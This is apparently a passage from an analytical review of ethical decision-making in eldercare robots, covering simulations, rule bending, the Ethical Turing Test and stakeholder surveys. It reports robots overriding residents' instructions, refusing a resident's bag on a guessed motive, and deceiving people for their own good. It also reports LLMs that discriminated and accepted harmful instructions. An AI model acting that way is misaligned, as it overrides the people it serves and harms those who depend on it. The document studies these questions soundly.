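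Automated checking also cannot establish that the rules are the right ones. It compares one formal description with another, and the two can agree perfectly even if both omit the resident's actual needs. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), what is obviously reasonable to people in a situation is very difficult to state as requirements for a machine.

### Rules that a language model reads

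Rules for robots run by language models can be written in ordinary prose, without thresholds or triggers. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AutoRT, which used such models to assign tasks to a fleet of robots, included a set of rules that its developers called a robot constitution. One rule excluded tasks involving people or animals, which would prevent a robot from doing care work.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a collection of undesirable situations, partly from hospital injury reports, and had models write and amend constitutions to deal with them. The best result matched human judgements of what is desirable 84.3% of the time, which was better than the results with human-written constitutions or with none.

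This figure and the 750 correct answers from 750 measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that computed rules are more ethical. De Sanctis and colleagues measured agreement between a program and its own rules, while Sermanet and colleagues measured agreement with people. The rehabilitation robot has no score for agreement with people.

Language models can fail badly at this task. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues gave several models questions and instructions that a robot might receive. The models' answers discriminated between people by disability, nationality, religion and other characteristics. Models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. The researchers examined the models' answers rather than moving robots, and the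 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But they do show that a model's general knowledge of right and wrong doesn't guarantee that it will refuse an instruction that would harm someone who depends on a mobility aid.

The curtain example shows the difference between computing a rule and interpreting it. Given the conditions "asked", "undressed" and "not distressed", a computed rule always refuses to open the curtains, and an engineer can list all eight combinations of the three conditions in advance. No one can list in advance every situation that a language model instructed to protect the resident's privacy might have to interpret. The model might correctly keep the curtains closed for a woman wrapped in a towel, even though no table of clothing includes that case. It might also open them because a visitor claims that she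 never minds. The same instruction can produce different actions when someone words the request differently, and tests can estimate how often this happens but cannot rule it out.

When the Go-playing program AlphaGo was new, Alaieri and Vellino argued in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that people can trust an autonomous robot only if it applies known principles deterministically and predictably. They also thought that rules would give clearer explanations than learned behaviour. A language model can now explain any choice fluently, but its explanation may not describe what caused the choice. When a robot computes its choice from a rule with exceptions, an explanation that cites the exception that applied does describe the cause.

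Designers can combine the two by letting a language model talk to the resident and propose actions while computed rules check each proposal. De Sanctis and colleagues allow for this, since the robot beneath their enforcing software may plan by any method, including a learned one. The guarantee then covers how the rule responds to its conditions. If a language model also judges whether those conditions are met, for example whether "leave me be, love" was a refusal of help, the robot's decision to call still depends on an interpretation that nobody has verified.

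## What simulated care scenarios have found

Researchers study how a care robot would behave over several hours by putting a model of it in a simulated flat, letting a program play the resident, and recording what happens. A checker can prove that the robot's rules are consistent without such a scenario. Simulations are inexpensive and harm no one, but their results depend heavily on what the researchers write into them.

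### One demonstration and 1,024 situations

In 2017, Anderson and colleagues demonstrated the design of the value-driven robot but did not run an experiment. The demonstration could show that the robot's perceptions, duty values and principle work together. However, they did not compare the robot with an alternative, such as one that gives two reminders and then sends a message, or measure outcomes such as missed doses or unnecessary calls to the overseer. The demonstration therefore could not show that a patient is better off with the learned principle than with a simple timer.

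A much stronger test could have covered every situation the robot might perceive. The ten perceptions that Anderson and colleagues list allow at most 1,024 situations, and many of those make no sense. For example, the battery cannot be both low and fully charged. If the patient can also ignore only a warning she has received, and refuse a medicine only after a reminder, 432 situations remain. At ten decisions a second, the robot could go through them in under a minute. An ethicist could then read the complete table of its behaviour in a day or two.

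Without such a table, a simulated run shows only how the robot behaves in the few situations that the scripted patient happens to produce, and faults in other situations stay hidden. However, the table would cover only single moments. Whether the robot nags depends on how the patient's answers lead from one situation to the next, and researchers need a real or simulated patient to study that.

Researchers can check every situation here only because the robot's perceptions are coarse. If a robot tracks the exact time since it last saw the resident, or its battery level, it has too many possible situations to list, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

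### Seven scenarios without answers

*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) proposes seven scenarios drawn from research on eldercare robots and from informal discussions with care workers, elderly patients and families.

| Scenario | Values in conflict |
|---|---|
| A remote caller steers a telepresence robot into a common room where some residents do not want strangers to see them | Autonomy and privacy |
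| A resident takes a call in the room of a bedridden patient who does not want to be seen or heard | Autonomy and privacy |
| A resident takes a call in her own bedroom while she has a visitor | Autonomy and privacy |
| A monitoring robot's patient goes into a bedridden patient's room | Privacy and wellbeing |
| A robot watching a sleeping patient from across the room, because she refuses close filming, detects an odd movement but may be wrong | Privacy and wellbeing |
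| A patient tells the robot not to follow her into the bathroom | Autonomy and wellbeing |
| A patient does not take her medicine after a reminder | Autonomy and wellbeing |

The last scenario is the medication dilemma, which Ramanayake and Nallur credit to the Andersons and Berenz. A low battery can complicate several of the other scenarios, because the robot must either stop watching the patient while it recharges or stay and risk soon being unable to help her.

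The scenarios have no set correct answers. A facility that uses telepresence robots for doctors' visits may want the caller to go wherever he needs to, while one that uses them for family calls may put residents' privacy first. Ramanayake and Nallur ask only that designers choose the robot's response deliberately and make it explicit, so that it surprises nobody.

They suggest that the robot might alert someone if missing a dose of the medicine could be fatal, but accept the refusal of a painkiller. If the patient cannot make her own decisions, for example because of dementia, they suggest that the robot might always put her wellbeing first. That last suggestion is too broad, since a woman with early dementia may know that a certain tablet makes her sick.

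Giving the robot an extra action can make a scenario much easier to resolve. At the door of the bedridden patient's room, it could call a care worker instead of going in, which protects both the patient's privacy and the other patient's wellbeing. But an unnecessary call may take the care worker away from someone who needs help more.

Ramanayake and Nallur warn that handling all seven scenarios would not make a robot ethical. They think that enough scenarios could determine whether its behaviour is acceptable in the real world, but they do not say how many that would take. The bathroom scenario alone varies with the length of the visit, the patient's physical health, her past falls, her memory, her mental health and the robot's battery. Even if each of these had only two possible values, there would be 64 versions of the scenario.

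### The resident who does not come out of the bathroom

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), Ramanayake and Nallur simulated the bathroom scenario to test rule bending, in which a robot normally obeys its built-in rules but sets one aside when doing so serves the people concerned. The idea comes from research on human behaviour, where Morrison described it in 2006 as pro-social rule breaking.

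The simulated flat is a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The robot's job is to follow the resident and record her daily activities so that others can look for signs of cognitive problems. It can see three squares in any direction but not through walls. The resident walks along a path the researchers entered, and on her way into the bathroom she tells the robot not to follow. Her bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Each step of the simulation represents 30 seconds.

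The robot can only stay outside, go in or go to its charging station. It cannot knock or call a care worker. It also accepts commands only from someone it can see, so once the woman is behind the bathroom wall she cannot tell it that she is fine.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared three versions of the robot:

- **The fixed-rule robot** obeys three rules. It must not enter a room that the resident has told it to keep out of until she lifts the ban, it must move away when told to, and it must not go to charge when its battery is above 25%.
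- **The utility-based robot** gives each option a score for autonomy, wellbeing and availability, and combines them into one number.
- **The rule-bending robot** has the same rules and scores, but also a case base, which is a store of situations with an expert's opinion of what the robot did in each. An experienced eldercare practitioner validated it. To judge a new situation, the program finds the three most similar cases and lets them vote, with closer cases counting for more.

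The rule-bending robot also has a "character", a set of numbers from 1 to 10 for how much weight it gives to autonomy, wellbeing and availability. According to the preprint of *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), the robot favours breaking a rule only if the expert opinion and the character both support it. In the experiment, the researchers set wellbeing to 9 and the other two to 3.

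The three robots went through five cases:

| Case | Fixed-rule robot | Utility-based robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary 10-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. 20-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 4. 10-minute visit, battery at 8% | Leaves to charge at step 26 | Leaves to charge at steps 1 and 36, and returns to look for her at steps 9 and 44 | Leaves to charge at step 26 and returns to look for her at step 47 |
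| 5. 10-minute visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The second case is the best evidence for rule bending. If the woman has collapsed, the rule-bending robot reaches her about 15 minutes after she went in. The utility-based robot takes more than two hours, and the fixed-rule robot never reaches her.

In the third case nothing is wrong, but the same robot walks in on her five minutes before she would have come out. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that it violated her autonomy for no benefit and that both alternatives did better. They blame the robot's limited view of the flat. Its short list of available actions is at least as much to blame, because a robot that could ask through the door whether she was all right would have had no reason to go in.

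The five cases also do not show how often each kind of visit occurs. The rule-bending robot goes in once a visit has lasted about one standard deviation longer than average. If the lengths of a woman's ordinary bathroom visits follow a bell curve, about 16% of them last longer than that. If she goes six times a day and tells the robot to stay out each time, it would still go in about once a day.

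### Did autonomy improve?

In their abstract, Ramanayake and Nallur claim that rule bending upholds values such as autonomy better without sacrificing beneficence. They report what each robot did and when, but give no totals for autonomy or wellbeing that would support the claim directly. The robots' actions suggest the opposite for autonomy. The fixed-rule robot stays out of the bathroom in all five cases, as the woman asked. The utility-based robot enters against her instruction in two cases and the rule-bending robot in three. In each of those three cases, the utility-based robot enters later or not at all.

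The rule-bending robot gave up some autonomy for faster help, as its designers had specified by setting wellbeing to 9 and autonomy to 3.

The published formulas make it possible to follow the trade-off step by step. Autonomy scores 1 if the robot obeys an instruction, 0 if there is none, −0.7 if it disobeys and −1 if it physically restrains her. Going in to look for her always scores 0.7 for wellbeing. Otherwise, the wellbeing score depends on *T*, the number of steps since the robot last saw her:

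Wellbeing = 2 / (1 + e^(*k*(*T* − 30))) − 1

The 30 steps are her average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes. The number *k* determines how steeply the score falls. It is about 0.06 for a resident in normal health with no past emergencies, and about 0.37 if she has had three.

In the 20-minute visit, when she has been out of sight for 15 minutes, staying out scores 1 for autonomy and 0 for wellbeing, while going in scores −0.7 and 0.7. Staying out still has the higher total, 1 to 0. The rule-bending robot goes in because it does not add up the scores, and its case base and character both allow it to break the rule at this point.

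The utility-based robot does add up the scores. It also includes a term for the battery, but this is the same for both options and so doesn't affect the choice. Without that term, going in gives −0.7 + 0.7 = 0. Staying out gives 1 plus a wellbeing score that falls towards −1 but never reaches it, so the total is always above 0. By these formulas, the robot should never go in, however long the woman has been on the floor.

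The robot still went in at step 271, when the two options differed by less than a millionth of a point. The program probably treated them as equal, and in a tie the robot falls back on its ordinary priority of following the resident. Its wait of more than two hours was therefore an accidental result of the particular numbers used. If disobeying her scored −0.6 instead of −0.7, the robot would go in after about 40 minutes, and at −0.8 it would never go in.

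The wellbeing formula has a more serious fault. Past emergencies make the curve steeper on both sides of the 15-minute mark, so they raise the score before it as well as lowering it afterwards:

| Time out of sight | No past emergencies | Three past emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 10 minutes | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | −0.29 | −0.95 |

For the first quarter of an hour, the formula rates a woman who has had three emergencies as safer than one who has had none. Her health has a similarly odd effect. The normal value is 1, and lower values flatten the curve. At 0, presumably the worst possible health, her wellbeing score stays at 0 however long she is missing. None of the five cases changes her health, so the experiment could not reveal this.

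In the fifth case, the rule-bending robot enters the bathroom roughly five minutes after losing sight of the woman. Staying out would score higher on both measures at that point, with 1 for autonomy and almost 1 for wellbeing, compared with −0.7 and 0.7 for going in. The decision must therefore come from the case base. Ramanayake and Nallur say that the robot recognised the change in context and acted accordingly, but this also means the woman can no longer spend more than five minutes alone in her bathroom.

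That case is also inconsistent. Her visit is supposed to last 20 steps, but the utility-based robot goes in to check on her at step 82, long after she should have left. Either she stayed much longer than described or the robot entered an empty bathroom.

### Who wrote the test

Ramanayake and Nallur wrote the resident's path, the formulas for her values, the rules and the robot's character, and then judged the results themselves. This makes the comparison partly circular, because a robot designed around certain ideas about autonomy and wellbeing is likely to do well in a test based on the same ideas.

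The fixed-rule robot was at a disadvantage because its rules set no limit on how long the resident may stay in the bathroom. The researchers left such gaps on purpose, because real sets of rules have them too. That is a fair reason, but this gap is easy to fill. With the exception "unless she has been in there for more than 15 minutes", the fixed-rule robot would go in at about the same time as the rule-bending robot in the second and third cases. In those two cases, the experiment therefore compared a robot whose rules lacked an exception with a robot that had learned one.

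A defender can reply that a simulation can be useful without being neutral. It can expose a failure that the people who built it would prefer not to find, as the 20-minute visit did. All three robots also faced the same resident, so the differences between them came from their designs rather than luck. The formulas and code are public, so anyone can change a number and see the effect.

This reply holds for failures but is weaker for comparisons. A robot that walks in on a woman who is perfectly well has failed, however the researchers score it. But the utility-based robot's long wait, which makes the rule-bending robot look quick, depends on the value of a weight to about the second decimal place. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that they created the formulas for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones.

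### Six missed doses and four characters

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) applied rule bending to the medication dilemma to test how much a robot's character changes its behaviour. They varied the importance of the medicine (low, medium or high) and whether the resident had already missed two doses, which gave six cases. Their examples in *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, their research slides, are a painkiller for low importance, a blood-pressure medicine for medium and insulin for high.

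The robot chooses whether to log the dose, remind the resident or alert a care worker, and it has two rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must alert the care worker if she acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. One experienced practitioner supplied the opinions in its case base.

Four characters take part. Two give high priority to the resident's autonomy, but one accepts very little risk and the other accepts a lot. The third is moderate in everything, and the fourth gives high priority to her wellbeing and accepts a lot of risk.

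Suppose the woman acknowledges a reminder for a painkiller and leaves the tablet on the table. It is the first dose she has missed.

1. The second rule requires the robot to alert the care worker.
2. The program scores the options for autonomy. Recording the missed dose has a positive score, and alerting the care worker counts the same as disobeying her. Every reminder after the first costs more autonomy than the one before.
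3. It also scores them for wellbeing, using a curve based on the gamma distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve. The score is lower for important medicines and after several missed doses, so recording a missed painkiller does little damage here. Another reminder always receives the same fixed bonus.
4. The program looks up the practitioner's opinion in similar cases. If it agrees with the rule, the robot follows the rule.
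5. If the practitioner would rather let the matter rest, the character becomes important. It sets limits on how low the scores may be and how much risk is acceptable. A high value for autonomy relaxes the limit on the autonomy score. Within the limits the robot breaks the rule, and outside them it alerts the care worker.

The results in the slides contain seven different outcomes, shown here by letters. Robots with the same letter had the same result.

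| Medicine | Doses already missed | Autonomy, low risk | Autonomy, high risk | Moderate | Wellbeing, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | A | B | B | C |
| Blood pressure | 0 | D | E | D | F |
| Insulin | 0 | F | F | F | F |
| Painkiller | 2 | A | G | A | F |
| Blood pressure | 2 | F | F | F | F |
| Insulin | 2 | F | F | F | F |

The robot's character clearly affects the result when little is at stake, but it makes no difference in three of the six cases. The moderate robot never has a unique result, and the one that values wellbeing has the same result in five of the six cases. Ramanayake and Nallur observe that extreme characters do not lead to extreme behaviour.

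This follows from the fourth and fifth steps, where the character only settles disagreements between the rules and the practitioner. When both favour alerting the care worker, the robot will do so whatever its character, even if autonomy is at its maximum and the robot accepts any risk. A woman who has carefully decided against taking her blood-pressure tablets could ask for the character that gives her choices the most weight, and the robot would still report her to the care worker after two missed doses.

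This may be a sensible safeguard, since it stops a careless setting from disabling a rule that an expert supports. But "high autonomy" then does not describe what the robot will do. Ramanayake and Nallur note that the people in charge of the robot can also adjust its case base. In practice, the opinions stored there may matter more to her than the autonomy setting.

### What the two ethicists rated

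Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists from outside the project to rate each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). With four robots and six cases, this produced 48 ratings. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the reaction as positive overall, although they note that some characters received low ratings more often than others.

The ethicists' ratings are better evidence than the researchers' own verdict on the bathroom cases, but weaker than one might expect from 48 ratings. In the cases where all the robots had the same result, the ethicists rated one outcome four times. Counting each outcome once per case leaves 12 outcomes instead of 24. The 12 repeats still have some value, because the ethicists also considered whether the behaviour suited the robot's character.

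They also took the robot's rules and the practitioner's opinion into account. A rating of 4 therefore means roughly that the robot behaved acceptably given what its designers had put into it, not that the ethicist would have chosen those rules or would want this robot in her mother's flat. The ratings are still partly circular, though less so than in the bathroom study.

The ethicists' objections are more informative than the overall reaction. One found it unacceptable for the robot to keep asking the resident to take her medicine. The designers had meant the repeated reminders as a compromise, but the ethicist evidently saw them more as pestering.

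The second ethicist gave only neutral ratings to the two robots set to value autonomy for how they dealt with the blood-pressure medicine after two missed doses. All four robots had followed the rules, but the ethicist expected these two to do more for the resident's autonomy, even if they had to override the expert's opinion, which no character setting can make a robot do.

### Do the cases carry over?

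Rule bending depends on a store of judged cases, so it has the same problem as the Andersons' principle, that a new situation may not resemble any earlier case. Ramanayake and Nallur tested this by giving the robot situations missing from its case base. They compared its behaviour with what it ought to have done in three ways: the difference in the resident's expected utility, the order of the robot's actions and their timing.

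The robot did better with more cases and, in most conditions, with more varied ones. It needed a reasonably precise description of each case. It had only a limited ability to apply cases from one dilemma to another, and this worked better for some dilemmas than for others. The slides give the direction of these results but not their size.

The limited transfer makes it less likely that a modest number of agreed cases will cover a care robot's work. It does not directly test the Andersons' principle, which generalises through clauses instead of looking up similar cases. A clause about harm applies to bathroom care as readily as to medication, but only after somebody has worked out how much harm is involved in leaving a woman alone in the bathroom for 15 minutes, and cases about tablets do not help with that.

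### A robot that refuses to fetch a bag

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that refuses a resident's request, whereas in the medication dilemma the woman refuses and the robot has to respond. The paper is a proposal written for a competition at ICRA, a large robotics conference.

Mohammed lives in a care home where smoking is forbidden. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses cigarettes. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers him the chewing gum already in the room. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke.

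The proposed solution is "intelligent disobedience", a term from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would put their handler in danger. The robot works through five steps:

1. **Global objectives:** it holds certain constant aims, here the health and safety of the people in the home.
2. **Local objectives:** it works out what the person wants now, which is to relax.
3. **Plan recognition:** it works out how he intends to do so, which is by smoking.
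4. **Consistency check:** it compares this plan with the global objectives and finds a conflict.
5. **Mediation:** it looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as suggesting meditation or a talk with a nurse.

How the robot refuses a request to smoke depends on who is asking. It might tell a visitor without Mohammed's depression only that smoking is not allowed. With Mohammed, it apologises and suggests other ways to relax, because a blunt refusal could make his depression worse.

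The third step is the weakest. The robot's list of ways to reduce stress contains only chewing gum, meditation and smoking. Since Mohammed has turned down the gum, the robot infers that he wants the bag for cigarettes. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use for entertainment. If so, the robot has refused to bring him his own bag because its designers did not include phone use in the list.

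They also admit that their framework assumes Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, although he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. The framework imposes no particular ethics, so designers have to decide when the robot should disobey. Its five steps give a useful order for asking questions, but they don't determine how much weight to give a depressed man's wish for a cigarette against the state of his lungs. The Andersons at least try to answer that kind of question with their clauses.

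Paster and colleagues planned a simulation but report no results. The robot would have had Mohammed's personal details and fixed objectives, and would have reported only whether it would fetch the bag or refuse. They would have measured its accuracy by varying the story and the desired outcome. This test would be circular in the same way as the bathroom study. If the designers had entered "refuse" as the right answer, the robot would be marked correct for refusing even when the bag held a phone.

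Their other plan would avoid some of this. In a video game, one participant would play the resident, using a medical profile, and another would play the robot. The researchers would measure how long the two took to settle each request and how satisfied the "resident" was. A participant might argue, lie about the bag or give up, all unscripted. Speed would be a doubtful measure, though, because the robot could end an argument about the bag most quickly by giving in and fetching it.

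### When a language model plays a part

Language models can now supply the conversation that these simulated robots lacked. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* suggested using one to phrase the robot's reasons, and more recent work has tried such robots with people. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a pilot study of a GPT-reinforced robot for communicating with patients, and a comparative study in a hospital geriatric unit. The comparative study looked at performance, engagement and what users thought of the robot, which are different questions from whether a robot should report a missed dose.

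A language model could also play the resident. The woman in the bathroom simulation can only walk along her path and give a few fixed commands. If a language model played her, she could say that she will take the tablet after her soup or that her daughter told her to stop, or she could pretend that she has already swallowed it. These responses would show designers who had provided only for "refused medication" which cases they had missed.

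If a model played the resident, researchers would no longer have to write her behaviour themselves. They would still write the values and the score, so the number that represents her autonomy would be just as arbitrary. They also could not assume that the model would refuse medicine as a real woman with early dementia would. If a similar model controlled the robot, the robot might interpret the simulated resident's behaviour more accurately than a real resident's.

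Realism matters less when designers use a simulation to find faults. If a simulated resident says something a real one might say, and the robot responds by withholding help, the designers have found a fault even if the simulation is unrealistic overall. If the robot makes no mistakes in ten thousand such conversations, they have learned only how it treats the language model playing the resident. To estimate how often it would fail a real resident, they would need to know how often real residents say each of those things.

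## Do ethicists, the public and people in care agree with the robot?

Researchers who make up a simulated resident, her values and the scoring can hardly learn from the simulation whether anyone else agrees with them. Some have therefore asked ethicists, members of the public, older people, relatives and care staff for their views. The two ethicists who rated Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robots in 2024 judged what a robot did hour by hour. Most of the other participants answered questions about short written cases or talked about what they value in care.

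### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to ethics in 2014. In their Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and a program respond to the same dilemmas, and researchers count how often they choose the same action. The program passes if a significant number of answers match, but Anderson and Anderson set no threshold.

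They tested four principles that GenEth had learned, one for each of these domains:

- **Medication reminding:** whether to notify an overseer about a patient's medicine.
- **Treatment reconsideration:** whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision.
- **Search and rescue.**
- **Assisted driving:** whether a car's automatic control should take over from the driver.

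The test had 28 multiple-choice questions. Seventeen used cases from which GenEth had learned the four principles, and 11 used new cases. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered all the questions. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. The test did not cover the value-driven robot's ten-clause principle, which came later.

### What the 88% includes

The project's ethicist agreed with the program on every question. Her agreement on the training questions was to be expected, and Anderson and Anderson find her agreement on the new ones reassuring. Her agreement on the new questions is evidence that the principles extend her judgement as she would, but not that anyone else shares it. The other four ethicists disagreed with the program 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, so they agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

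Leaving out the ethicist who worked on the program weakens the claim of consensus more. At least one ethicist disagreed with the program on 11 questions, but the dissenters were never a majority, and Anderson and Anderson conclude that the ethicists reached a consensus on all 28. Since there were 17 dissenting answers and no more than two on any question, two ethicists must have dissented on six questions and one on the other five. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions, and the program had a majority only when her answers were counted.

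Anderson and Anderson give no separate percentage for the new questions. These are the harder test because the program had to generalise to answer them, whereas somebody had entered the verdicts for the training questions. The 17 dissenting answers could all concern the new questions or all concern the training questions, so from the totals alone, the outside ethicists' agreement with the program on the new questions could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

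The 88% agreement is therefore evidence only that a few other ethicists mostly accept these verdicts on simply described cases. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so if the questions offered only those two, guessing would have matched about half the answers, well below 88%.

The ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration. Anderson and Anderson play down this disagreement because they think a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain. But treatment reconsideration is the doctor's version of the medication dilemma, and they developed the robot's version from it. A robot that warns a patient who has refused her medicine comes close to trying again to change her mind, so the domain the ethicists disagreed about is hard to separate from the one Anderson and Anderson consider suitable.

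They expect a better score if they reword the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. This could raise the score for the wrong reason, since part of an ethicist's skill is noticing which features matter. Their suggestion to give each clause a degree of certainty, based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases that produced it, is more promising. A robot built this way could tell a carer that its choice depended on a verdict of three ethicists against two.

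### Right answers from a bad clause

A program can choose the same action as an ethicist for a reason she would reject. For example, the driving principle did well in the test, but under one of its five clauses, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher for keeping the car in its lane, regardless of its effect on anyone's safety.

If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, steering back would do more to keep the car in its lane, so by this clause the system should take over. Under another clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better at preventing imminent harm, so the system should not take over. The principle then ranks each action above the other. None of the eight driving questions described such a case, so the test could not reveal the fault.

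In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) argues that the moral basis of a machine's decisions must be transparent, even if the machine behaves morally. She directs this argument at systems that learn their behaviour without explicit principles. GenEth's principles meet her demand, since anyone can read the clause about lanes and see what is wrong with it. The Ethical Turing Test makes no use of this advantage, because it counts answers without examining the clauses.

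Anderson and Anderson defend the test as a measurable standard. It compares the program's answers with an ethicist's, and a rising number of matches is evidence that a principle is improving. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethical behaviour is too vague to measure. Without a count like this, nobody could tell whether a revised principle was better or merely different. The count does not address the objection about reasons, but a second test could do so by showing ethicists the clause behind each answer and asking whether it is a good reason in that case.

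### Deceiving someone for her own good

The public can disagree with ethicists as well as with a robot. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ethicists and the public about deception, which none of the value-driven robot's seven duties mentions.

In one scenario, an older adult makes mistakes while sorting pills and becomes frustrated. A deception might keep her engaged. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and the opponent could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

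In January 2020, 100 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered yes or no according to their own view. The researchers then invited 30 ethics experts, of whom 22 replied. The experts answered according to five theories in turn: utilitarianism (seeking the best overall consequences), Kantian ethics (following duties that bind every rational person), John Rawls's theory of justice, the ethics of care, and virtue ethics. They could also answer "uncertain", and did so in 22% of their answers about the pills and 38% of those about the game. The researchers left these answers out.

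For each theory, Chen and colleagues looked at respondents who would allow deception in one scenario but not in the other. A McNemar test gives the probability that such people would lean so heavily one way by chance:

| View | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, five games lost |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.0553 | below 0.001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
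| Theory of justice | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When both people were doing badly, the public and four of the five theories were stricter about deceiving the older adult than about deceiving the child. After a single mistake, only the ethics of care showed a significant difference (p < 0.05).

That exception depends on very few people. The exact form of the test gives a p-value of 0.03125 when six experts distinguish between the scenarios and all six lean the same way. With only five such experts it gives 0.0625, the value for Kantian ethics, so one expert's answer separates the significant result from the Kantian one.

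The experts and the public also agree on less than it seems, because someone can be stricter about pills than about a game and still allow some deception over pills. The experts reported what each theory implies, which may not be what they would do themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the serious consequences of a sorting mistake explain the difference, but the scenarios also differ in the person's age and the kind of deception.

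A robot with the Andersons' seven duties would have difficulty representing even this limited agreement. If it told a woman that her heart tablet was a vitamin, it would have to count the lie as a loss of autonomy, and under clause 7 a small gain in preventing harm could outweigh that loss.

### Autonomy as the ruling value

People who might live with such a robot have had their say too. ACCOMPANY, a project funded by the European Union, adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that can fetch things, as a home companion for frail older people. Two of its members, the philosopher Tom Sorell and the medical ethicist Heather Draper, wrote its ethical framework. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, name six values:

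- **Autonomy:** being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- **Independence:** being able to pursue these goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- **Enablement:** having the means to realise one's choices.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain and harm readily.
- **Privacy:** being able to live as one chooses without being watched.
- **Social connectedness:** seeing friends and family regularly, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

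Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy normally comes first, because an older person is an adult with a life of her own to lead. A middle-aged man may choose companions his family dislikes, even if he depends on his daughter for meals and laundry. Sorell and Draper see no reason to allow an older person less freedom unless age has impaired her ability to decide.

Safety can outweigh autonomy when someone's life or physical well-being is under threat, but not every time they risk a bruise. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up and let her switch off its prompts about the frame. Similarly, if a pipe leaks, the robot may shut off the water without asking, but it should then ask her rather than an outsider what to do next.

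The value-driven robot has different priorities. Because of clause 7, a robot that scored the bruises as a harm could keep interrupting her. Professional ethicists support both designs. They agree that autonomy and safety matter but disagree about which should take priority when little is at stake, as in most of a care robot's decisions.

Sorell and Draper also consider whether a person should have less say the more her carers sacrifice for her. They are not persuaded, and they place the burden of proof on the carers. However, their framework assumes a user with a moderate physical disability and nearly full mental abilities.

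### Four stories for 55 older people

The project then took these values to focus groups. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, describe 21 groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They report the views of the 55 older people, who met in nine groups and discussed four stories in which the values conflict:

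| Person | Conflict | Views in the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | The robot prompts her to walk, which she finds uncomfortable | Many sympathised, but some thought that by accepting the robot she had agreed to cooperate |
| Frank | He resists an online fishing forum that might give him company | Some said his "no" should stand, while many would put him under some pressure |
| Nina | The robot encourages her to be polite to it, so that she will be politer to people | The Dutch groups were much more in favour, while a British participant called it infantilising |
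| Louis | He wants nobody told about his falls, and he gambles online | Many said the money was his to enjoy, while others would limit his gambling |

The participants valued autonomy highly, though they did not use the word. They also looked for ways to avoid a conflict. One suggested that Marie's robot could let her finish her television programme and then walk with her. All the groups tended to approve of reminders, including those to take medicine. Draper and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps someone carry out her own plans, whereas a lesson in manners is meant to change her.

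In response to Frank's story, a French participant also suggested deceiving him by pretending to press the wrong button on the robot, so that he would come across the forum seemingly by chance. Some people in care would not object to a robot that used such tricks, at least if it used them on other people.

The most important disagreement was about Louis's falls. Participants thought he was entitled to try to stand up by himself, but they were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help, even if he could not get up. They preferred roughly the same order of values as the philosophers Sorell and Draper. Like them, they did not settle when the robot should step in, and there was no clear consensus on this among participants.

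### When reporting a refusal counts as respect

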